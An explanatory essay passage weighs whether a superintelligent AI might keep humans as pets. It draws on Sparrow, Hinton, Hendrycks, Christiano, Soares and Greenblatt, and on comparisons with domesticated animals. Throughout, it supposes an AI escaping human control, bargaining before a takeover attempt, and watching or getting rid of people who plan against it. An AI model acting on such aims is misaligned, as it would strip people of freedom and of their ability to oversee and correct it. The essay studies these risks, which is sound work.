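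Sparrow considers several replies. An AI might interfere only for people's own good, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow thinks this would help only if people could stop the AI when they disagreed, and that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can overthrow a government. Engineers might instead make an AI that could never want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that this is possible, and points out that making an AI's aims permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

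He expects people in this position to behave as pets do, trying to please the AI and finding it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. He concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect has a strong reason to halt the research that could lead to it.

This objection concerns freedom, not survival, and Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. Someone who thinks freedom means only the absence of actual interference could also say that people the AI left alone were free. But many people would share Sparrow's unease about the guards who might make it easy for an AI to spare humanity.

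Hinton's comparison with a mother does not remove the problem. Parents have great power over their children, but courts and neighbours can check it, and children grow up. Animal cruelty laws also put some limits on pet owners. If an AI had no equal, nobody could check its power. An AI that fed and housed people and controlled their births for generations would have domesticated them, even if it treated them kindly.

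### How far does the comparison with animals hold?

Most arguments about whether an AI would keep people draw on how people treat animals. But people evolved to eat animals, whereas an AI runs on electricity and would have no reason to farm people for food. An AI would therefore be less likely to keep people in the worst ways that people keep animals, and it would also lack the main reason people keep so many of them.

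People also evolved to care for their young, and some of that care goes to pets. An AI did not evolve this way, so it is less likely to feel affection for people unless training produces something similar. Parental care also harms animals, because parents clear forests and kill predators partly to provide for their children. An AI without offspring would lack that motive, though it might want resources for copies of itself.

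The most hopeful difference between people and sheep is that people are shaping their possible keeper, while sheep had no say in what shepherds were like. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that AI resembles a domestic animal more than a wild one. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but dog breeders selected against aggression and got mostly friendly dogs. People likewise decide which AI models to develop and release, and customers want models that are safe and polite.

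The comparison with dogs has limits. Human Progress itself acknowledges that dogs still bite and livestock still fight for their lives after thousands of years of breeding. It also cites Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who thinks competition between companies and armies works like natural selection and will favour selfish AI. People are also losing control over how AI is "bred", as Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research tasks. Breeders could watch how their dogs behaved in the conditions where the dogs would live, but a company can't observe how an AI treats people after escaping human control without letting it escape.

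People, unlike animals, can bargain, but bargaining over work or land protects them only while they have something to withhold. Greenblatt suggests that an impatient AI might be more willing to accept a deal with people before it tried to take over, which would make the period before a takeover attempt the best time to negotiate. Being able to talk would still help people later if the AI cared about them at all, because they could tell it when its help was doing harm. But talking also lets people plan together, which gives a less caring AI a reason to watch them or get rid of them.

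Almost all the evidence about keeping other species out of affection comes from people. The capuchins that adopted a marmoset are a rare exception. Ants feed their guests, but only because the guests deceive them. Many human societies keep pets, but they are not independent cases because people everywhere share the same evolved feelings. Christiano thinks even a single case should stop anyone from putting the chance of a slightly kind AI near zero. Soares thinks human kindness depends on details of our evolution that AI training is unlikely to repeat.

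The two cases may also be connected, because AI models learn from what people have written. They could learn some human concern for weaker creatures, but equally they could learn from other human behavior, such as how people treated the wolves and bears that got in their way.
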